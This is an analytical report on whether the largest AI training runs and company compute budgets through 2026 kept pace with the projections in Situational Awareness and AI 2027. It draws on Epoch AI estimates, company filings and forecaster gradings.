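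Whether companies can sustain this spending is less clear. The five largest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course for capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. So far lenders have been willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* examined Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. But a gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build, so Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster for about 2028 would cost around $380 billion at today's prices, half of the hyperscalers' total capital spending in 2026.

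### Why the largest training run can still fall behind

Enough hardware exists for a training run on Aschenbrenner's projected path. Reaching 2.1e27 FLOP, his implied level for the end of 2026, requires about 675,000 H100e for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100e and could perform 3.5e27 FLOP in that time at the same utilisation. But SpaceXAI rents out part of the site, and such a run would take almost all the remaining capacity, leaving little for the other models in training there.

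A training run can be much smaller than its site would suggest. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models. According to Epoch AI, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 of them, or about a third. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

A company's total fleet is an even less reliable guide to its largest possible training run, because the chips are spread across many sites and are also used for other work. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 250,000 (14%) were at Abilene. Epoch AI reports that about half of the company's computing in 2025 went to serving users. If OpenAI doubled its fleet by renting chips at a dozen small sites for ChatGPT, its largest possible run would stay the same size unless it could link those sites.

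The world's stock of AI chips is even more weakly connected to the size of the largest training run. At the end of 2025, most AI chips were outside the five leading labs and were used to run other companies' models, recommend videos and choose advertisements. Dean's forecast of the stock could therefore come true even if no company ever trained a model like Agent-1.

Released models also lag behind the largest data centres because sites keep growing between pretraining and release. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e, or 100,000 GB200s, from December 2025 until late May 2026. OpenAI reported using close to that number of GB200s to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI did most of the pretraining in the spring, Astra took up the whole site. The site had doubled by the time OpenAI released the model in September, and it had doubled again by November. The record for single sites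 doubles every seven months, so when a model is released seven months after its pretraining, the largest site is twice as big as it was during pretraining.

Training compute has also grown faster than the computing capacity of the largest site, at 5x a year compared with 3.3x, and developers can't keep making up the difference with longer runs. In late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e if the trend held, but it expected the largest site to have 2.0 million by October 2027. To stay on trend, a developer would have to link several sites for one run, as Google did for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and reserve them all for months.

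## How companies divided compute between training runs and other work

The largest data centre a company can use limits the size of its training runs, and companies use most of their chips for other work. OpenAI's chip fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025, but GPT-5, released that year, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The table compares OpenAI's largest estimated training run in each year with the total compute its fleet could have supplied that year at 30% utilisation. The 2026 fleet size is an extrapolation, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra is the middle case for pretraining in 16-bit arithmetic.

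| Year | Average fleet (H100e) | Fleet's total for the year (FLOP) | Largest estimated run (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,000 | 2.0e27 | GPT-4.5, 2.1e26 | 11% |
| 2025 | 900,000 | 8.5e27 | GPT-5, 5e25 | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 3.5 million | 3.3e28 | GPT-6 Astra, 7.8e26 | 2.4% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the fleet's yearly compute capacity rose about 17-fold, while the compute used in the largest training run rose less than fourfold. Even if reinforcement learning doubled Astra's training compute, the model would account for less than 5% of the fleet's capacity. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, other models and serving users.

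### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The best-documented split is for 2024, when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread in the accounts) over multiple years. Epoch assumed that "multiple" meant two and estimated actual research spending at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

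Epoch then estimated what it cost to train the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It chose those dates because models come out some months after the company pays for the computing. It counted only the final training runs that produced the released versions, not the trial runs developers do beforehand to reduce the risk of failure. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total, at about $390 million based on the middle of Epoch's ranges for cluster size, run length and rental price. GPT-4o would have cost roughly $30 million. The final runs cost about $480 million in total, which is 9.6% of spending on R&D compute and 7% of spending on all compute.

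The estimate that final training runs used 9.6% of R&D compute rests on uncertain inputs. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. If OpenAI spread its research bill over four years instead of two, R&D compute was $7 billion and the final runs' share falls to 7%. GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether every input is at the low or high end of its range. But even $1.2 billion is 24% of $5 billion, so the finding that final runs were a minority of R&D compute is much more certain than the 9.6% figure.

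### The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose their spending on R&D compute. Both publish most of their models, which makes their final runs easier to estimate than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

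| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | ~$480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | ~$32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | ~$27 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu divided each model's FLOP by the useful speed of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive.

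MiniMax's ratio is the least certain. A large part of its training bill is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the denominator still includes MiniMax's video research. The period covered by the R&D bill is also unclear, because a separate Epoch AI breakdown lists almost the same amount, $142 million, for only the first three quarters of 2025. If that is the correct period, a full year cost more and MiniMax's ratio may be nearer 17%.

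Final runs used a minority of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so OpenAI in 2024 was not an isolated case. The pattern held even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others and is in a different country with a different business. Three companies are too few to explain why their ratios differ. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its ratio is close to OpenAI's. None of the periods extends past September 2025, so the ratios can't show whether the split changed in 2026.

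These ratios also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or while someone fixes a bug, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If utilisation was 40% for the final runs and 20% for the rest of R&D, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would have used 18% of the FLOP.

### The 40% in AI 2027

Dean assumed in *AI 2027* that the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training runs. This is not comparable to Epoch's figure of 7% for OpenAI's final runs, because Dean's category includes every attempt at a next-generation model, successful or not, while Epoch's includes only runs that led to a release. The training line in OpenAI's own figures is a closer match to Dean's category.

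| Use of compute in 2024 | Dean | OpenAI's reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 44% |
| Synthetic data, experiments and other research | 25% | 29% |
| Serving users | 33% | 26% |
| Monitoring | 2% | – |

Dean's guess was good on this comparison, although he drew on some of the same press reports, so it was hardly an independent success. His finer divisions are harder to check because OpenAI's accounts don't separate experiments from synthetic data. He put experiments at only 4% of compute and assigned most of the remaining research compute to synthetic data.

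Dean's projection was less accurate in 2025. He expected the share of compute used to serve users to fall to 30%, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving. According to leaked accounts, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for serving and $4.1 billion on compute for R&D, which puts serving at about 40%. If training kept the same share of OpenAI's R&D compute as in 2024, it took about 30% of the company's total compute in 2025.

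A shortfall from 40% to 30% is small. A much larger error comes from counting the whole training budget as the FLOP of a single named model, as AI 2027 does for Agent-0 and Agent-1. OpenAI spent only about $480 million of its $3 billion training budget, or 16%, on final runs of released models. Even with exact figures for OpenAI's fleet and training budget, this method would have overestimated the compute of its largest model about sixfold, or somewhat less after allowing for the better utilisation of final runs.

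### What limits a single run

A company could get a bigger model from the same chips by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't pay, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and better methods and still finish first. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 3x a year, and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. Together that is about 4x a year, or 12% a month. Delaying a twelve-month run by one month, with the same finishing date, loses 8% of the training time and gains 12% in efficiency, so waiting is better. Delaying a four-month run by a month loses 25% of the time, so waiting is worse. The two effects balance at:

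longest worthwhile run = 12 months ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 8.6 months

Epoch's 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain. If methods improved only 2x a year, the formula would give 12 months. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a company can't adopt new methods once a run has begun. It allows for adding new chips during a run, which Epoch thinks engineers can manage.

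Run lengths have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that continues, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit doesn't explain the small runs of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably took three to five and a half months, so OpenAI could have trained for longer. The limit will matter more from 2027, when further growth has to come from more chips.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expected a return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, but it later cut its projection for Cedar Rapids, one of the sites due to open in that period.

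Data is a limit of a different kind, because money doesn't buy it as readily. At Vladimir Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, his upper limit of 200 trillion different tokens would suit a pretraining run of:

6 × (2e14 ÷ 120) × 2e14 ≈ 2e27 FLOP

That is two to three times the middle estimate for Astra. A larger run would have to repeat text, use model-written text, or put the extra compute into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that suitable tasks for reinforcement learning may also run short.

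Chips in a training run can't serve paying users, and using them for training meant giving up much more revenue in 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that the company's revenue per dollar of compute rose from under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Renting 250,000 H100e for three months at $2 an hour costs about $1.1 billion. At the company's average revenue per dollar of compute, those chips would have brought in about $0.7 billion at the earlier rate and $2.3 billion at the later one. The lost revenue is probably larger, because the average includes research chips, which earn nothing directly.

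This assumes that customers would have bought the extra capacity, and the evidence suggests they would. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, developers cite usage limits as a sign of a shortage. It also assumes that Anthropic can switch chips between jobs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that the company spent years building to place work on different suppliers' chips. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, which the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Since Anthropic was paying a premium for chips at short notice, it probably had few to spare.

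Anthropic has customers only because it trains good models. The revenue it gives up by using compute for training is therefore a reason to keep runs short and no larger than necessary, but only a weak reason to skip them.

### Postponed runs, or a measure that no longer works

Single runs may have grown slowly because developers postponed the large ones until reinforcement learning no longer produced gains with little compute and bigger clusters were ready. Epoch AI took this view in September 2025, noting that companies had kept building data centres while their runs stayed small, so training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

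GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI had postponed large pretraining runs. The company went back to one within months of getting a site for it, and apparently used the whole site. GPT-4.5 took about 30% of OpenAI's average fleet in 2024. Astra's 100,000 chips were only about 10% of the fleet in the spring of 2026, partly because OpenAI's other chips were at other sites.

The other interpretation is that the FLOP of a single run no longer reflect how much a company invests in a model. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model got smaller. At $2 per H100-hour, GPT-5's 5e25 FLOP would have cost between $70 million and $200 million, depending on how much of it was reinforcement learning, or about 1 to 2% of that year's R&D compute spending. Model quality had also become less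 closely tied to training compute. Epoch found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs were growing 5x a year.

The usual definition of training compute excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be large. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI might have used GPT-4o to generate 500 trillion tokens and kept about one in sixteen. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so each token kept would have taken 32 FLOP per parameter to produce, while training on a token takes 6. For a new model the same size as GPT-4o, generating the data would have taken more than five times as much compute as training on it.

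Research by AI agents also uses compute outside the training run. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The share of the fleet this takes is unknown, but Dean guessed 4% for 2026.

The evidence so far favours postponement as the explanation for 2025, when a shortage of sites coincided with a source of gains that took little compute. The evidence is weaker for 2026, because OpenAI's largest run grew again with Astra but used a far smaller share of the fleet's compute than in 2024.

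The next training runs should show which of the two explanations is right. If OpenAI uses most of the enlarged Abilene site for one run of about three months, that run will use around 3e27 FLOP, which would mean that large runs had been delayed by a lack of data centers. If OpenAI instead divides the site among smaller runs, synthetic data and serving users, and still releases a much better model, then the size of its largest run will have become a poor measure of the company's effort.

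Final runs' share of R&D spending would be a more direct test. It would recover towards the 10% of 2024 if the runs were only postponed, but stay at a few per cent if the change is lasting. Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would publish the necessary figures when they went public. Anthropic's filing gives $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), but that figure combines research, training and serving. Calculating the share would also require the chip-hours of at least one Claude training run, which Anthropic has never disclosed.

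## The estimates set against both projections

As far as outsiders can tell, the largest training runs have roughly kept up with the projections in *Situational Awareness* but have fallen well short of those in *AI 2027*. An error of a factor of two in one estimate could undo the match with *Situational Awareness*. The shortfall against *AI 2027* is too large for such an error to erase, but most of it disappears if the comparison uses all of a company's training compute instead of only its largest run.

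### Model by model

The table sets estimates for the main models beside both projections. The half-OOM path starts from GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP at the end of March 2023 and runs to each model's release date. The last column divides each estimate by the training compute of the latest model OpenBrain has finished by that date in *AI 2027*. That model is Agent-0 (1e27 FLOP) from the end of May 2025 and Agent-1 (4e27 FLOP) from the end of February 2026.

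| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Half-OOM path (FLOP) | Ratio to path | Ratio to latest Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 7.6e25 | 0.5 | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 1.8e26 | 2.5 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 1.9e26 | 1.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 2.5e26 | 0.6 | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 2.9e26 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5e25 | 3.2e26 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
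| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2e26–5e26 | 4.4e26 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Claude Mythos models | Spring 2026 | 5e26–1.3e27 | 7.3e26 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 8e25–8e26 | 9.1e26 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.02–0.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 7.8e26 (3.9e26–1.6e27) | 1.1e27 | 0.7 (0.4–1.5) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 5e26–3e27 | 1.2e27 | 0.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.8 |

The estimates up to GPT-5 come from Epoch AI. The later ones are either outsiders' guesses or calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, and those for 2026 cover only pretraining. The path figure for the Mythos models is for the end of April.

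Both forecasts describe the largest training runs, so the models that held the compute record matter most. GPT-5 used a sixth of the projected compute, but OpenAI had chosen a small run, and Grok 4's earlier run was ten times as large as GPT-5's. Grok 3 was about ten months ahead of the projected path, and Grok 4 was about six months ahead. If GPT-6 Astra is the largest run since Grok 4, and the middle estimate of its compute is right, the record is now about three months behind the projected path.

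Nobody outside the companies knows which 2026 model used the most training compute. Mythos 5 may have used as much as 1.3e27 FLOP, a figure Vladimir Nesov calculated from electric power. That would be well ahead of the path in spring 2026 and a little below the 1.6e27 FLOP the path reaches at the end of the year, but only a third of Agent-1's compute. Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic, while Dean counted 16-bit operations. Halving Nesov's figure to match Dean's reduces it to about a sixth of Agent-1's compute.

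The largest run of 2026 is probably bigger than the middle estimate for any one candidate. If Mythos 5, Astra and Argon each had a one-in-three chance of exceeding 1e27 FLOP, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one exceeded it would be 70%. But all three estimates depend on similar guesses about utilisation and number formats, so the chances are correlated and the true probability would be lower.

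### If only Epoch's database counts

In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI's list of key findings still named Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. If no larger run exists by the end of the year, the record would be 32% of the half-OOM path, an eighth of Agent-1's training compute, and a twentieth of the 1e28 FLOP that *AI 2027* projects for late 2026. The half-OOM path passed 5e26 FLOP at the end of 2025, so the record would be a year behind that path.

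But the list was partly out of date. It still gave New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100e, as the largest known data centre, although Meta's Prometheus had passed that size in May. The line about Grok 4 could be just as old, and so predate Astra's release. Astra would also have needed only about two months of pretraining on 100,000 chips, at 40% utilisation, to pass 5e26 FLOP. The lack of a newer record in Epoch's data more likely means that larger runs have not been estimated than that none took place.

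### How easily the verdicts change

The next table shows how the ratio to the half-OOM path changes with the starting date and with a factor-of-two error. The last two columns keep the March 2023 start.

| Run | From March 2023 | From end of 2022 | From August 2022 | Half the estimate | Twice the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
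| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.3e27 FLOP, end of 2026 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Situational Awareness starts its path in August 2022 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Using that start date nearly halves every ratio, which is almost the same effect as halving the estimate. Only Grok 3 is ahead of the path in every column. Grok 4 and Astra are each ahead in some columns and behind in others.

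Starting the path in August 2022 is fair only for runs whose training end dates are known. If Astra's training ended three months before its release, its compute would be about half the level on that path.

Counting post-training, by contrast, raises the ratio. If reinforcement learning used half as much compute as Astra's pretraining, the total would be about 1.2e27 FLOP, or 1.1 times the path from March 2023. Astra is therefore consistent with Aschenbrenner's assumption of half an OOM a year, but is weak evidence for it, because a somewhat higher or lower rate would fit just as well.

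None of these changes brings Astra close to Agent-1's compute. Astra reaches about 30% of it if reinforcement learning is included, and about 40% if the middle estimate is doubled. The comparison also favors Astra, because in AI 2027 OpenBrain is partway through training Agent-2 by September 2026. In 2025, Grok 4 could have nearly matched Agent-0, but only if the most generous reading of xAI's launch slide, 9.3e26 FLOP, is correct.

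The result is very different if all training is counted. The table applies Dean's calculation to OpenAI's estimated fleet, assuming 30 to 40% of it was used for training at the same 30% utilisation.

| Period | OpenAI's average fleet (H100e) | All training (FLOP) | Dean's figure (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 – May 2025 | ~460,000 | 9e26–1.2e27 | 1e27 (Agent-0) | 0.9–1.2 |
| July 2025 – February 2026 | ~1.4 million | 2.6e27–3.5e27 | 4e27 (Agent-1) | 0.7–0.9 |

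The ratio for Agent-0 is too favorable because Dean rounded that figure down from 1.5e27. Even so, OpenAI's training budget was close to the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, while Dean assumed that the leading company would have 9% of the total stock during Agent-1's training.

OpenAI's largest released training run at the end of February 2026 was probably still GPT-4.5, which used a twentieth of Agent-1's compute. OpenAI therefore had either 5% or 70 to 90% of what *AI 2027* projected, depending on whether single models or budgets are compared. The 5% figure tests the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, which is about single models, and the 70 to 90% figure tests Dean's supplement, which forecasts budgets.

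### Whether growth is still 5x a year

The table extends Epoch's measured trend forward from GPT-4 at 5x a year and at 4x, the lower end of the interval. The last column gives the actual growth rate from GPT-4 to each model.

| Model | At 4x a year (FLOP) | At 5x a year (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.9e26 | 4.4e26 | 4.6e26 | 5.2x |
| Grok 4 | 4.9e26 | 8.2e26 | 5e26 | 4.0x |
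| Mythos models | 1.5e27 | 3.0e27 | up to 1.3e27 | up to 3.8x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4e27 | 5.2e27 | 7.8e26 | 2.9x |

Grok 3 was almost exactly on the trend, and Grok 4 was at the bottom of the interval. The 2026 models seem to have fallen below the interval. Adding reinforcement learning raises Astra's rate only to about 3.2x. A 2026 model would reach even the 4x line only if its compute were near the top of its possible range, such as Argon at 3e27 FLOP or Astra in the highest 8-bit case.

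Starting from GPT-4 may exaggerate the slowdown, because a record-setting model can be above the trend line, but starting from GPT-3 gives a similar result. Training compute grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.3x a year. Extending the comparison to Astra's middle estimate lowers the rate to 3.5x a year.

Epoch AI's dashboard still put growth in training compute at 5x a year in November 2026. A trend fitted to six years of data can hide a change in growth in the final year, especially when the newest models have no published estimates. The dashboard also puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. The 5x figure could therefore be right for most of the period even if growth slowed sharply in 2026.

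In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would slow as clusters took longer to build. xAI had completed its first cluster of 100,000 H100s in 122 days, but one to two years was more typical, and Epoch expected sites with more than a million GPUs to take one to three years. Epoch was too pessimistic about some sites, including Meta's Hyperion. It cited a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, but now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

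### When a run will pass 1e27 FLOP

Agent-0's 1e27 FLOP has become a popular threshold among forecasters. Josh You forecast in Transformer that no new pretraining run would reach it before 2027. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued that data centres able to supply the next step up, 100 times GPT-4's compute, take time to build.

Forecasters were more optimistic about a slightly different question. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), they estimate the chance that someone trains a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The consensus in December 2025 was 81% for an American developer and 55% for a developer elsewhere, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. You's forecast covered only pretraining, while the RAND question covers all training compute, so a developer could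 meet RAND's threshold with a smaller pretraining run.

Under RAND's rules, the outcome depends on disclosure as well as compute. A developer's own statement takes precedence over an Epoch estimate, and RAND will consult other experts only if Epoch stops publishing estimates. A company could therefore train a model with 2e27 FLOP without disclosing it, and the question would stay open until Epoch published a figure. A single estimate that Epoch labels Speculative could settle the question, because RAND ignores the confidence labels.

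Traders on the prediction market Manifold had the same difficulty. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) includes the claim that a public model of 1e27 FLOP would exist by the end of 2025. The price implied a 57% chance in October 2025, according to an earlier version of the page, and a 28% chance in February 2026, after the deadline had passed. The market is small, but the February price fairly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knew.

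By December 2026, someone has probably trained a model with 1e27 FLOP, at least if reinforcement learning and 8-bit operations count. Astra's middle case passes that threshold if either is counted. Even if no 2026 model has passed it, the enlarged Abilene site could perform that many operations in about four weeks at 40% utilisation. An outside estimate from 2025 was that the site would produce models of 4e27 to 8e27 FLOP, perhaps in early 2027, after three months of pretraining and three of reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not have all 400,000 chips until November 2026, so six months of training would end close to RAND's deadline.

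The 55% estimate for developers outside the United States looks too high. Huawei's site at Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, would need almost a year to perform 1e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company would have to combine several such sites or find a much larger one abroad.

### How others have graded the forecasts

The most detailed outside check of *Situational Awareness* dates from June 2025, a year after the essay. It started the half-OOM path at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and measured how far each model on Epoch's list was above or below it. Grok 3 was 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs above the path, and Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 OOMs below. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, was 0.76 OOMs below. The check concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's rate.

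Two of the audit's results need correcting. It placed GPT-4.5 well below the path because Epoch's estimate at the time was 6.4e25 FLOP, but the later estimate of 2.1e26 FLOP puts the model almost exactly on the path. The audit also suggested that Behemoth might be close to the path after all, because the standard rule leaves out optimiser updates and communication between chips, which could multiply the total by two to six. Adjusting only Behemoth makes the comparison inconsistent, since Epoch's rule leaves the same overheads out of every estimate. Communication also takes time without adding many operations.

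Two broader reviews followed in 2026, but neither adds much on compute. The March review used the AI model Claude for most of its checking, through web searches, and Google's Gemini for two rounds of criticism. A mid-year scorecard rated three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Its on-track rating for growth in compute and algorithms came from the June 2025 audit. The three published gradings therefore provide roughly one set of compute measurements, all from before GPT-5.

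The reviews are more useful on money, where both found that AI investment had matched or passed Aschenbrenner's projection while revenue was behind. In March 2026 the highest figure for a single company's annualised AI revenue was about $60 billion, compared with the $100 billion he had extrapolated for mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. It calculated how fast events had moved on each prediction relative to the scenario, and the overall pace for 2025 was 58 to 66%, depending on the method. Compute growth was "mostly on pace", possibly except for the size of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5, though it stressed that its uncertainty was extremely wide.

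That guess is less favorable than Epoch's estimates, which put Grok 3 and Grok 4 each at more than twice GPT-4.5's compute. The guess and the estimates can be reconciled if GPT-4.5's compute was near the top of its possible range, at 5.7e26 FLOP.

A shortfall looks smaller when measured by pace than by a ratio of FLOP. *AI 2027* projects compute rising from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Agent-0 in May 2025, passing 7.8e26 FLOP after about two years. On the middle estimate, Astra took nearly three and a half years to reach that level. Its pace since GPT-4 is therefore about 60% of the projected pace, even though its compute is only a fifth of Agent-1's. A run of 1.3e27 FLOP in spring 2026 would have a pace of about 75%.

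The August 2026 update raised the overall figure to 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may come from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, which were considered old. Removing poor results raises the average, and one of the benchmark predictions had done very badly. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

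Removing the compute predictions probably had the opposite effect. In the February grading, 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. The equally weighted mean of all 15 was 75% and the median was 84%, both above the headline range. The compute predictions had presumably done better than the rest.

There is little sign that the authors graded their compute forecasts generously, although people who grade their own forecasts have an incentive to. They used the less flattering average as their headline, published their spreadsheet and pointed out an error in one of their original graphs. They were also stricter about the largest run than Epoch's data required. The more serious problem is that they decide which predictions remain in the test. After August, their published pace can no longer show whether the compute forecast for late 2025 was right, and an outside grader would probably have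 kept that forecast in the test.

### From compute to capabilities

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, claims that AI could do a researcher's work by 2027. That depends not only on more compute but also on better algorithms, on unhobbling, and on how much these three improve AI's abilities. Even if the compute forecast was exactly right, the chapter could have misjudged the resulting improvement.

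Most of Aschenbrenner's critics disputed the conversion, and someone who expected diminishing returns could still have accepted his whole compute path. Both sides expected companies to build much larger clusters, so that growth doesn't favour either view. A collapse in compute growth would have been more informative, because it would have removed one of the main causes of progress that Aschenbrenner relied on.

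The results for 2025 show that compute is only loosely connected to capability and its effects. Compute was mostly on pace with AI 2027, according to the AI Futures Project, but measures of capability and its effects were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was behind the scenario. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the project had published by mistake.

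GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with a quarter of the compute. This suggests that the FLOP of the largest run isn't the main driver of progress, and the broader record supports that. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Over much of the same period, the largest run grew by only about 1.4x a year, measured from Grok 3 to the middle estimate for Astra. If training FLOP had been the main cause of progress, progress should have slowed.

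However, this is evidence against the size of a single run as the cause, and only weakly against compute in general. Companies used far more compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and some of that work produced the methods that made GPT-5 possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. The 3.4x that Dean projected for his leading company's chips falls between these rates. OpenAI also returned to a much larger pretraining run for Astra, which it would have had little reason to do if scale no longer helped.

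GPT-5 is also consistent with *Situational Awareness*, because Aschenbrenner lists step-by-step reasoning as an example of unhobbling. If physical compute falls short and capabilities still arrive on time, a defender can credit unhobbling, for which he gave no yearly rate. This makes the essay harder to refute, but it also makes the compute path a weaker test of the whole argument.

*AI 2027* gives compute little weight in its grading for a related reason. It averages the results within each category first, so the seven compute predictions count as one category among several. Most of the *AI 2027* team's uncertainty about timelines concerns how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and the team can track capability directly. By August 2026 the team had also come to doubt that a single number for training compute could determine a model's capability at all.

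This is a sensible way to grade a forecast of AI progress, but it makes the overall pace a poor guide to whether the projections for inputs such as training compute were right. The February forecast still takes compute into account. Extrapolating from the pace of 2025 alone put the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and the number of human researchers moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

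Settling disputes about what the models can do requires direct tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index, and none met its standard for an employee. No one could have predicted that result from a better estimate of either model's training compute.
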